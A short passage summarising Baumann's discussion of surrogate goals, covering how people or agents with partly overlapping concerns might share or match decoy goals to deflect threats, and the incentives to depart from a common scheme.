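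The relatives could solve this by sharing a surrogate goal, but people whose concerns only partly overlap would not want to share one completely, because they would then face threats meant for others. Baumann suggests matching surrogate goals to original goals so that people with similar concerns have similar surrogates. He sees no obvious way to get everyone to adopt the same scheme, and some would be tempted to depart from it. An agent might choose a rare surrogate goal, hoping that few threats would target it, or a popular one if the others who shared it were strong enough to suppress threats.
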